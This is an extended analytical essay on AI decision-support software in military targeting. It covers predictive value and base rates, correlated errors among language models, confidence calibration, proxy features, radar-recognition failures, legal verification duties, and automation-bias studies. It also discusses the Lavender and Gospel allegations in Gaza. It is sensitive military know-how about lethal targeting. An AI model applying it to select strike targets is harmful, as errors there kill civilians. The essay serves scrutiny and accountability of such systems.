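Nobody has counted the weapons stores in the commander's town, but their number can be estimated from the number of flags. If n of the town's 1,000 buildings are weapons stores and the test results hold there, the program should flag 0.9n + 0.05(1,000 − n) buildings. It flagged 67, which gives n = 20. About 18 of the flags would then be true and 49 false, a predictive value of 27 per cent.

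That estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the rate in this town were 6.7 per cent instead of 5, the program would produce about 67 flags even if the town had no weapons stores. So the staff should treat 27 per cent as a rough guide and look for other evidence of how many stores there are, such as captured supply records.

The program is a good way to decide where to look, even though its predictive value is low. In the region, it reduces the number of buildings that analysts must study from 10,000 to 925 and misses only 50 of the 500 stores. Its identification of a building is still a poor reason, on its own, for a strike.

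Even specialists can use "rate of false positives" for two different quantities. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) defines it as the rate at which a system wrongly classifies things that are not targets, but later uses the phrase for a system in which two of every ten proposed targets are wrong. In the region, the first quantity is 5 per cent and the second is 51.4 per cent. A commander who hears that a system has "5 per cent false positives" should ask whether that means 5 per cent of the things that are not targets or 5 per cent of the proposed targets.

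### A second check

Suppose staff check all 925 flagged buildings against a different source, such as informants in the region, and this check confirms 90 per cent of the true flags and 10 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 405 weapons stores and, on average, 47.5 civilian buildings. The predictive value rises to 89.5 per cent, just under the 90 per cent threshold that applies if a mistaken strike would do nine times as much harm as a lawful one would do good.

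The same two checks can justify more confidence in one place than in another, depending on how common weapons stores are there. Across the region, the odds that a building is a store are 1 to 19 before any check. The machine flags 90 per cent of stores and 5 per cent of civilian buildings, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 19. The second check passes 90 per cent of stores and 10 per cent of civilian buildings, so passing it multiplies the odds by nine, to 162 to 19, or a probability of about 90 per cent. In the town, where stores are rarer, the odds start at 1 to 49 and reach only 162 to 49, or about 77 per cent.

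Staff may multiply the figures like this only if the checks are independent, meaning that once we know what a building really is, knowing the program's result doesn't help us predict the result of the second check.

If a reviewer who sees only the program's output replaces the informants, he passes 95 per cent of the true flags and 95 per cent of the false ones, because nothing on his screen distinguishes them. About 428 weapons stores and 451 civilian buildings remain, and the predictive value is still 48.6 per cent. The target folder records two approvals, but the second adds no evidence.

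Many real checks fall between these cases. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 10 per cent of civilian buildings in training, where instructors choose the buildings at random. He wrongly passes 40 per cent of the civilian buildings that the program flags, which are harder to judge because many are furniture depots with guards and wide loading doors. If he still passes 90 per cent of the true flags, the predictive value is 68 per cent, well below the 89.5 per cent that his training error rate would give. A headquarters that wants to know how much its reviewers contribute should test them on civilian buildings that the program has wrongly flagged.

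Wolf distinguishes two ways a person can catch a system's errors. In a "human plausibility test", the person looks at some of the data the system used and asks whether the result looks right. In the other, the person checks a feature the system did not use. The second method is more likely to provide an independent check, though Wolf does not describe it in those terms. At the warehouse, an enemy who staged the deliveries would have fooled both the program and the analyst, because they relied on the same video.

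Independent sources can also disappear during an operation. Devitt imagines a drone that normally draws on its camera, a human operator and outside intelligence to identify a target. If the enemy cuts its communications, only the camera and the drone's software remain, and Devitt thinks the drone may have to withdraw.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that machine-learning systems make errors that look nonsensical to a person, even when they perform as well as or better than people on average. If so, a person who looks at the original picture may notice a mistake that a second program would repeat.

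In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) goes further and argues that armed forces should concentrate on how well a model fits into its human team instead of on its reliability. The example partly supports this, because the same program gives a predictive value of 48.6 or 89.5 per cent depending on who checks its flags. But if its false-positive rate fell from 5 per cent to 1, the predictive value would be 83 per cent before anyone checked the flags, so the model's reliability still matters a great deal.

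### When several models agree

According to *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), armed forces have integrated language models into military work in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. A headquarters might use one model to summarise the reports on a building and a second, from another company, to check the summary. Research on other tasks suggests that the second model would often repeat the first one's mistakes.

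*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using the two best models may therefore be a poor way to get two independent opinions.

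Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombia's legal system. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

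Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 perfectly matching ones. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with an average correlation of r, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

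n / [1 + (n − 1)·r]

independent forecasters would. For the three models, this comes to about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

Models can also be confident about the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found this for models from OpenAI and Anthropic in an exploratory comparison on only 46 questions.

None of these tests used intelligence reports, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. A summary is also easier to check than a forecast, because a reviewer can compare it with the original. Still, the finding that accurate models share more errors gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent checkers. And if the second model reads only the adviser's two-page summary, and the summary omits that the latest video is four days old, no improvement in the model will let it discover this.

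The enemy can also cause models and analysts to make the same errors. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists deception among the causes of skewed military data. A staged delivery of crates, for example, could mislead every model and analyst relying on the pictures.

### What a confidence score means

Many systems attach a score to each identification. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that 90 per cent of the buildings with a score of 0.9 are weapons stores. A calibrated system is not necessarily useful. If 5 per cent of the buildings in a region were weapons stores, a program that gave every building a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find them.

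A calibrated score can also become misleading when the base rate changes. Suppose that half the buildings in a developer's test set were weapons stores, and that 95 per cent of the buildings with a score of 0.95 were weapons stores, or 19 for every civilian building. If civilian buildings are 19 times as common as weapons stores in the region where the program is used, a building with that score has only a 50 per cent chance of being a weapons store, even if the program works exactly as it did in the tests.

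A system's confidence score may not reveal a fall in its performance. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One report, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program for recognising missiles. It did well in ideal conditions, but when testers changed the sensor's angle it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence score was still 90 per cent. The Air Force Times recalled Simpson's remark that the program "was confidently wrong" in its coverage of the Minab strike.

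*Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (Klonowska, 2026) draws on interviews with practitioners in the United States and the Netherlands to study how military staff use such scores. Staff struggled to interpret the scores and often found them frustrating, a reaction summed up in the thesis by the section heading "Just tell me if it's right". Some forces experimented with fixed score thresholds, partly so that users would reject the system less often. A threshold simplifies the screen, but a user who sees only "weapons store" cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one.

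Klonowska warns that a confidence score does not translate directly into the legal concept of doubt. In an interview with the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, she explained that "confidence" might mean near-certainty to an international lawyer, while in machine learning it is a statistical estimate that may not reflect how reliable the system is. Better calibration would narrow this gap but not close it, because even a perfectly calibrated score leaves out information the system does not have, such as an informant's report that the enemy emptied the building the night before.

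### Features that stand in for the legal ones

The facts that make a building a military objective often can't be seen from the air, so programs often rely on proxies, features that tend to accompany those facts. Wolf's simplest example is a uniform. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is usually good evidence that he does.

Where fighters wear no uniform, a system may combine many weak signs that a person is a fighter. Wolf imagines ten features, each of which raises that probability only slightly. The probability might be 90 per cent for someone with all ten, and 80 or 75 per cent for someone with nine, depending on which one is missing. Neither changing phones every few months nor belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant makes anyone a lawful target, but both were among the features used by Lavender, an Israeli system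 used in Gaza, according to disputed press reports.

Someone must then decide how many features are enough to identify a person as a fighter. Suppose, Wolf writes, that 99 per cent of the people who show every feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. Requiring every feature would flag few civilians but miss half the fighters. Requiring only 90 per cent of the features would find more fighters but also flag more civilians. This choice has legal consequences, even if an engineer makes it while adjusting a setting.

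A proxy can also stop working when circumstances change. If all the fighters in the training data belong to one ethnic group and all the civilians to another, a system may learn to treat membership of the first group as a sign of being a fighter. In a town where everyone belongs to that group, it would tend to flag civilians as fighters. A flagged civilian's neighbours might notice the error at once, but it would not be apparent from the system's score.

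Programs sometimes pick up unintended proxies. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested programs on radar images, which armed forces value because radar works at night and in bad weather. On a standard set of images showing ten kinds of military vehicle, one program named the vehicle correctly 99 per cent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle, leaving only a narrow frame of background, and trained and tested the program again. It was still right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The backgrounds in the training and test images were so similar that the program could often identify the vehicle from the background alone.

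### Conditions the testers did not try

Shaya repeated the experiment on a newer collection of images, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. A program trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil was right 96.8 per cent of the time on new images from the same places, but only 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Its accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent when Shaya showed it only the vehicles, so the background had been causing some of its errors.

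SARATR-X, a larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more than the first program did. The two scored about the same on the full images, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. In the new scenes, SARATR-X was right 16.8 per cent of the time.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's angle moved further from those used in training. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Training on more angles did not improve accuracy unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

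Gaps in the training data can also make a program confuse one thing with another. Shaya gave it images of most vehicle types from the test angle but left a few types out. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing types was 9 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images from that angle. The program mostly mistook the missing vehicles for types it had seen from that angle. In the town, a program could similarly mistake a furniture depot for a weapons store if the developer's overhead pictures included plenty of weapons stores but no furniture depots.

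The programs in these experiments sorted vehicles in public images into types, so the percentages do not transfer to military software or to warehouses. The results still make it hard to accept a high test score without knowing where the test images came from. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists coping with unseen conditions, new kinds of target and different sensors among the requirements for a good system.

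A moderate decline in accuracy would be enough to change the commander's decision. If the program's sensitivity in the region fell from 90 per cent to 60 and its false-positive rate rose from 5 per cent to 15, it would produce 300 true flags and 1,425 false ones. The predictive value would be 17 per cent.

In a war, it can take a long time to discover such a decline. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that one of the biggest challenges is understanding when a system fails. Users need to know, for example, if it misidentifies targets in the rain. She also said that engineers keep changing the data, the model and the interface after a system enters service, which she calls "tinkering", because training data rarely match the battlefield. These changes may be necessary, but she thinks updated systems usually cannot be adequately tested, and a small change to the code can have large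 effects. The developer's figures of 90 and 5 per cent may therefore describe a version that the headquarters no longer uses.

### Whether the duty to verify covers the system

Discussions of decision support have mostly been about what the human operator must do. Israel, for example, has argued that critics should consider the wider process in which its staff verify targets. On this view, a poor recommendation does little harm if people check it properly.

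Wolf accepts that people remain essential but argues that the duty to verify also applies to earlier choices about the system. He divides the process into stages. First, someone decides which class of people or objects the law allows forces to attack, chooses a method for recognising members of that class, and selects the features the method will use. The system then classifies candidates, and a person confirms or rejects the results. If nobody knows where the target is, someone must also locate it and confirm it is the right one.

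A mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on civilians. Wolf argues that the law could not achieve its purpose if it required care at one stage and allowed carelessness at another. In his example, staff carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, but their care is wasted because the commander orders the attack from a height at which the pilots cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones. The same reasoning applies to a warehouse program that uses badly chosen features.

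Wolf therefore thinks that the first precaution is to measure how often the system is wrong. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the system distinguishes civilians from lawful targets well enough to be used, or how much a better version would help. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Halving the errors would protect many people if two in ten proposed targets are wrong, but if only one in a hundred is wrong, it would protect far fewer and might not justify a long delay.

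Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which hardly describes an engineer who chose the features two years earlier. Wolf mostly avoids this problem by writing about what states must do. A narrower version of his argument is easier to defend. The commander chooses to rely on the program, so she must do what is feasible to find out how well it works, and her state must make that information available to her. Someone must still measure the error rate before the program reaches her headquarters.

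Klonowska similarly argues that commanders should actively question whether relying on a system is reasonable in the particular situation, and that managing its uncertainties is now part of their job. She also fears that repeated promises of improvement lead armed forces to accept flaws as normal, which could gradually change what counts as reasonable. A court that compares a commander with her peers should therefore be wary of assuming that a common practice is careful.

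### What a legal review can settle in advance

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. It is less clear whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that states should review such systems as rigorously as any weapon, because their recommendations affect decisions to use force. She also doubts that a review is enough, since some systems keep learning from new data and any advertised success rate may soon be out of date.

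Before the program is used, reviewers can still check which features it uses, demand tests on buildings from several regions, and blank out the buildings to see whether the program can identify them from the background alone. They can also limit how the armed forces use it. For instance, they might approve it for finding buildings that deserve a closer look but forbid anyone to treat its flag as confirmation of a target.

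Reviewers cannot know how many weapons stores a particular town will have next year, or whether an analyst there will watch the same video that the program analyzed. The predictive value depends on both the base rate and the checks, so reviewers can only explain how to estimate it. Their approval also applies only to the version they examined. A sensible condition of approval would be for engineers to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and for someone outside the team to decide whether the changes require a new review.

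### What the user should receive

In 2018, a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, whose report Devitt quotes, noted that an operator would need to know a weapon's characteristics and be assured that it suited the environment. The operator would also need enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and comply with the law. The same needs arise with software that recommends targets. No treaty lists the test results that must accompany such software, but a commander can hardly do everything feasible to verify a target if nobody has told her how often the program is wrong. For the warehouse, the useful information would be:

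- The sensitivity and the false-positive rate, with the number of buildings behind each. If the testers tried only 60 civilian buildings and saw no false flags, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent.
- The base rate in the test set, and the best available estimate for the town.
- Where the test images came from, which sensors and angles produced them, and in what weather. The testers should also explain how they kept near-identical pictures out of the training and test sets, since a program can recognise a picture that it has almost seen before.
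- How many of the test buildings with scores close to 0.92 were real weapons stores.
- The data that the program used for this building, so that staff can look for a source that it did not use.
- The version now in use, and the date and results of its last test.

Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* observes that neither the Pentagon nor allied armed forces publish the details needed to judge whether their targeting systems are valid. There may be military reasons to keep these details from the public, but those reasons do not explain withholding them from a commander who relies on the systems.

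Instead of the whole list, her staff could write on her slide that roughly one flag in four in this town is likely to be a real weapons store, that the estimate is uncertain, and that the program and the analyst relied on the same video. The crates and the phone call make the warehouse a stronger candidate than most of the other 66. But the staff cannot simply multiply the odds from the flag by the odds from the crates, because of the shared video. To get closer to 0.9, they need evidence from another source.

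## Reviewing a machine's recommendation before approval

The usual safeguard against a program's mistakes is to have a person review each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may add knowledge about the target, or may approve the recommendation without adding any.

A review adds knowledge only if the reviewer is more likely to approve a strike on a real weapons store than on a furniture depot the machine has mistaken for one. That depends on what the reviewer can see, how well he can judge it, how long he has, and what happens if he says no.

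### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that the program did not use, such as a phone call about a delivery on a flagged warehouse's street. Without it, he can catch only the mistakes anyone would notice, such as a swimming pool flagged as a target.

He also needs time. Suppose he must review the town's 67 flags by himself in an eight-hour shift. That leaves about seven minutes for each, and the video of the warehouse alone covers three nights. In seven minutes he could compare an address with the No-Strike List, but he could not search the video for chairs among the crates. An investigator should therefore ask whether he had time for a particular check rather than for a review in general.

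Competence matters as well. For the warehouse, the reviewer has to know how furniture depots in the region receive their deliveries.

Finally, the officer's refusal must have an effect. He may have formal authority to reject a flag but find it almost impossible to do so. For example, he may have to justify each rejection in writing to a superior who wants 50 targets by morning, while an approval takes one click.

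One missing condition can spoil a review. For example, a legal adviser may have the competence, time and power to stop a strike, but the summary he is given leaves out the date of the latest video.

### How easily advice changes people's minds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds without it. In most of the ten rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The experimenters described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right was chosen at random.

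Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the algorithm depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. People who got every practice round wrong followed the algorithm more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right.

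These figures measure how much advice changed people's answers, including changes from wrong to right, so they don't show how often it misled them. They suggest that a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer more trusting, but the researchers compared different people rather than training anyone.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one with a symbol marking the place as holding enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, which agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

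| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or withdraw reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. In the laboratory, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the online experiment, a machine that answered only through a text box changed people's minds nearly as often as a talking humanoid.

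The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real targeting procedures. Participants also could not discover that the robot was guessing, because the returning image contained no evidence of which symbol it had carried and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. They tended to defer to the robot on answers they were already unsure of, which would have been sensible if the robot had been competent. A reviewer who sees only a score is in much the same position, since he can doubt the program but cannot test it.

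People do better when they can examine the evidence, but they still follow a lot of bad advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 civilians to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. The advice was wrong for half of the faces. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct recommendations and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Attributing the advice to AI rather than to people made no significant difference. Participants were right 66 per cent of the time, about the same as an earlier group that had no advice.

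### Tests with cadets and soldiers

Military personnel may behave differently because they are trained and expect to bear the consequences. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the algorithm was right. For wrong advice alone, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while the civilians switched at about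 the same rate whether or not it had been tested.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the result but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives some reason for doubt, because a person's background in AI did not predict mistakes once they controlled for the person's group. The cadets might have differed from the civilians in motivation or in some other way. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

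The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the calculation seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. It uses 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets had an algorithm's advice. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would count as having rejected good advice.

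Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a much larger experiment, on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested the participants on it. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust), especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

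This result is evidence against the view that soldiers will approve whatever appears on the screen. Some of the caution may be legally appropriate, since the law probably requires more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. But caution improves a review only if people reject bad recommendations more often than good ones. Refusing a target in an experiment also has no consequences, whereas an officer in a war may be under pressure from a superior who is waiting for the list.

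Advice can also influence judgements that have no checkable answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced an imaginary dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 moved towards that option. The robot and the human had almost the same effect. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again.

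The study had no control group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if the effect is real, the last recommendation a reviewer hears may sway him even when it contains no new facts.

Soldiers often express scepticism about machines in surveys. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in an imagined war with a major power. But an officer's survey answers are weak evidence of how he will act when he has 67 files to review in one shift.

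### When a person improves on the program

The case for using software in targeting is that people also misidentify targets, and a program can catch some of their mistakes. Research outside the military partly supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

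On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks that required a choice among fixed options, which is the kind of task a reviewer faces when approving or rejecting a target.

The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse. In work by Cabrera and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the program 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the program 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task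 are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, competence would be one of the most important conditions of a useful review.

These experiments do not establish that a headquarters with a very accurate program should remove the reviewer. In most of them, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, whereas a targeting decision has parts that the warehouse program does not attempt, such as judging the military advantage of a strike. It may be better to give the person and the program the parts each does best. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and they showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance.

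A headquarters can also use the program to check its staff's judgements. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure, from other evidence, that a building is a weapons store, but the program does not flag it. By the developer's figures, the program misses 10 per cent of stores and correctly leaves 95 per cent of other buildings unflagged. The odds that the building is a store therefore fall from nine to one to about even, provided that the program's errors are independent of the analysts'. The staff would have a strong reason to look again. If the program has missed a real store, the second look usually causes only a delay, whereas a wrong flag that nobody questions can kill people.

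### What explanations, scores and practice change

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an explanation of a program's result, or a confidence score, made no significant difference on average. Neither may therefore be enough to keep reviewers from trusting programs at the wrong times.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Only 10 of the 74 publications included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Where people received explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Where people received both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment varied only the feedback,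 so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

If Berger and colleagues are right, it is hard to learn in targeting. A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building contained. When a reviewer rejects a flag, often nobody inspects the building, so he never finds out whether he was too cautious. A headquarters could supply the missing feedback in training by using buildings whose contents it already knows.

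In the experiment with Israeli personnel, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract quoted on Schneier on Security, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. But explanations can also backfire. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) observe that some remedies for overreliance seem to make it worse by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does. An explanation such as "guards, wide doors, vans at night" might reassure a reviewer even though it describes a furniture depot equally well.

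Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A program that performs well in its first weeks at a headquarters could create the same trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

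Having reviewers make their own decision before they see the machine's recommendation may matter more than the design of the screen. In face-matching experiments, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. It cites early evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports the same effect from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers.

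At a headquarters, an analyst could write down what she thinks a building is before she sees the program's score. But if she receives only files that the program flagged, she already knows how it classified each building. Staff would have to mix in unflagged buildings, which means more work for the same number of targets.

### The Patriot batteries and the Vincennes

Supervised automation killed people by mistake long before the current programs existed. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence systems killed three people. One of the accidents involved a British Tornado aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in how the system tracked objects automatically and how it distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also describe an error in an automated decision aid and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic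 settings.

Human supervision was not enough to prevent the Patriots' mistaken engagements. An air-defence crew has very little time to check a recommendation, because an incoming missile may arrive before they finish. Where the organisation expects operators to leave the automatic settings alone, an operator who overrides them takes a personal risk, even if the rules allow it.

The opposite mistake happened in 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

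No general rule about whether to trust the machine or human judgement would have prevented both disasters. Ordering crews to follow the machine might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, and ordering them to prefer human judgement would have had the reverse effect. Each crew needed a way to check the identification against other evidence, and enough time to do so.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

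The best-known allegations of empty review concern Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, described a program that marks people as suspected militants. Common Dreams reports that Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement in such systems. Another system, called the Gospel or Habsora, marks buildings. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the system generated targets "almost automatically".

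Longreads (2024) summarises claims that, early in the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the program had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure he was male, and often served only as a "rubber stamp". They did this although they knew the program made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

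The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli intelligence officers use AI to guide operations in Gaza | The military | Confirmed |
| A program called Lavender exists | Anonymous officers | The military did not deny it, according to Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI* |
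| Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets | Press reports based on anonymous officers | Alleged |
| About 10 per cent of cases were errors | Anonymous officers | Alleged, and it is unclear what counted as an error |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target | Anonymous officer | Alleged and disputed |
| People made the key decisions | The military | Asserted, without settling how much they checked |

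Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers spent only seconds on each name was probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the earlier choice of that level exposed civilians to error, and spending longer on each name might not have changed much.

The military and the officers may also be answering different questions. The military says who made the decision, while the officers describe how much that person had checked. Both could be telling the truth, because an officer can make the final decision in 20 seconds.

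If the officers' figures were correct and the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. One officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours. Checking whether each target was male would have removed any women but let through every man the program had wrongly marked. Such a check uses information the program may have lacked, but it gives little evidence of whether a man is a fighter.

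The accounts of six officers with direct experience are substantial evidence that some reviews were this cursory, but they cannot establish how common such reviews were across an army. Records of how long each file stayed open and what the reviewer looked at could help settle that question.

### Signs of an empty review

Investigators can look at what a reviewer did across many files. They often cannot ask him what he was thinking, and when they can, his memory may be unreliable.

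An approval rate close to 100 per cent is the simplest warning sign, but its meaning depends on how many mistaken recommendations reach the reviewer. If earlier checks have removed nearly every mistake, he should approve nearly everything. In the commander's town, about 18 of the 67 flags are likely to be right. An officer who confirmed 65 of them as weapons stores would have made at least 47 mistakes, however carefully he worked. The rate is therefore most informative when compared with an estimate of how many candidates are lawful targets.

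Reviewers can lower their approval rate without reviewing targets more carefully. If a headquarters tells them to reject more targets, they can comply by rejecting one in five at random, and the targets that remain will be no better than before.

A stronger test is whether a reviewer treats good and bad recommendations differently. Participants in the study by Pearson and colleagues followed 76 per cent of the correct advice and 43 per cent of the wrong advice, so they exercised some judgement, but not enough. A headquarters can measure the same difference by slipping files with known errors into the queue, provided that it removes them before anyone can act on them. A reviewer who catches half of these errors would approve ten such files in a row less than once in a thousand tries, so one who approves all ten is almost certainly catching fewer than half.

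Computer logs can also show signs that a reviewer is not checking recommendations properly. He may approve files faster than anyone could read them, or without opening the video. He may never ask for more intelligence, or give the same reason, word for word, for every approval. If his approval rate stays the same after an update that doubles the program's false flags, he is probably not checking for the program's errors. If superiors overturn nearly every refusal, they are more at fault than he is.

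These patterns describe a reviewer's habits but don't establish how he reviewed a particular strike. An officer who approves everything may have studied the warehouse carefully, and one who is usually careful may have been tired that night. An investigator needs the record for that target, showing what the reviewer opened, what information he had that the program lacked, and whether anyone had ever stopped a strike at that stage.

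## Letting a weapon find its own target

If the commander attacks the warehouse with a bomb guided to its coordinates, she knows which building she means to hit, however thin her evidence about the contents. If she instead launches a weapon that searches the town for weapons stores and attacks any building that matches its target profile, she approves a category of target and the weapon selects the building. When she activates it, nobody knows which building it will strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may also not know when or where the attack will happen.

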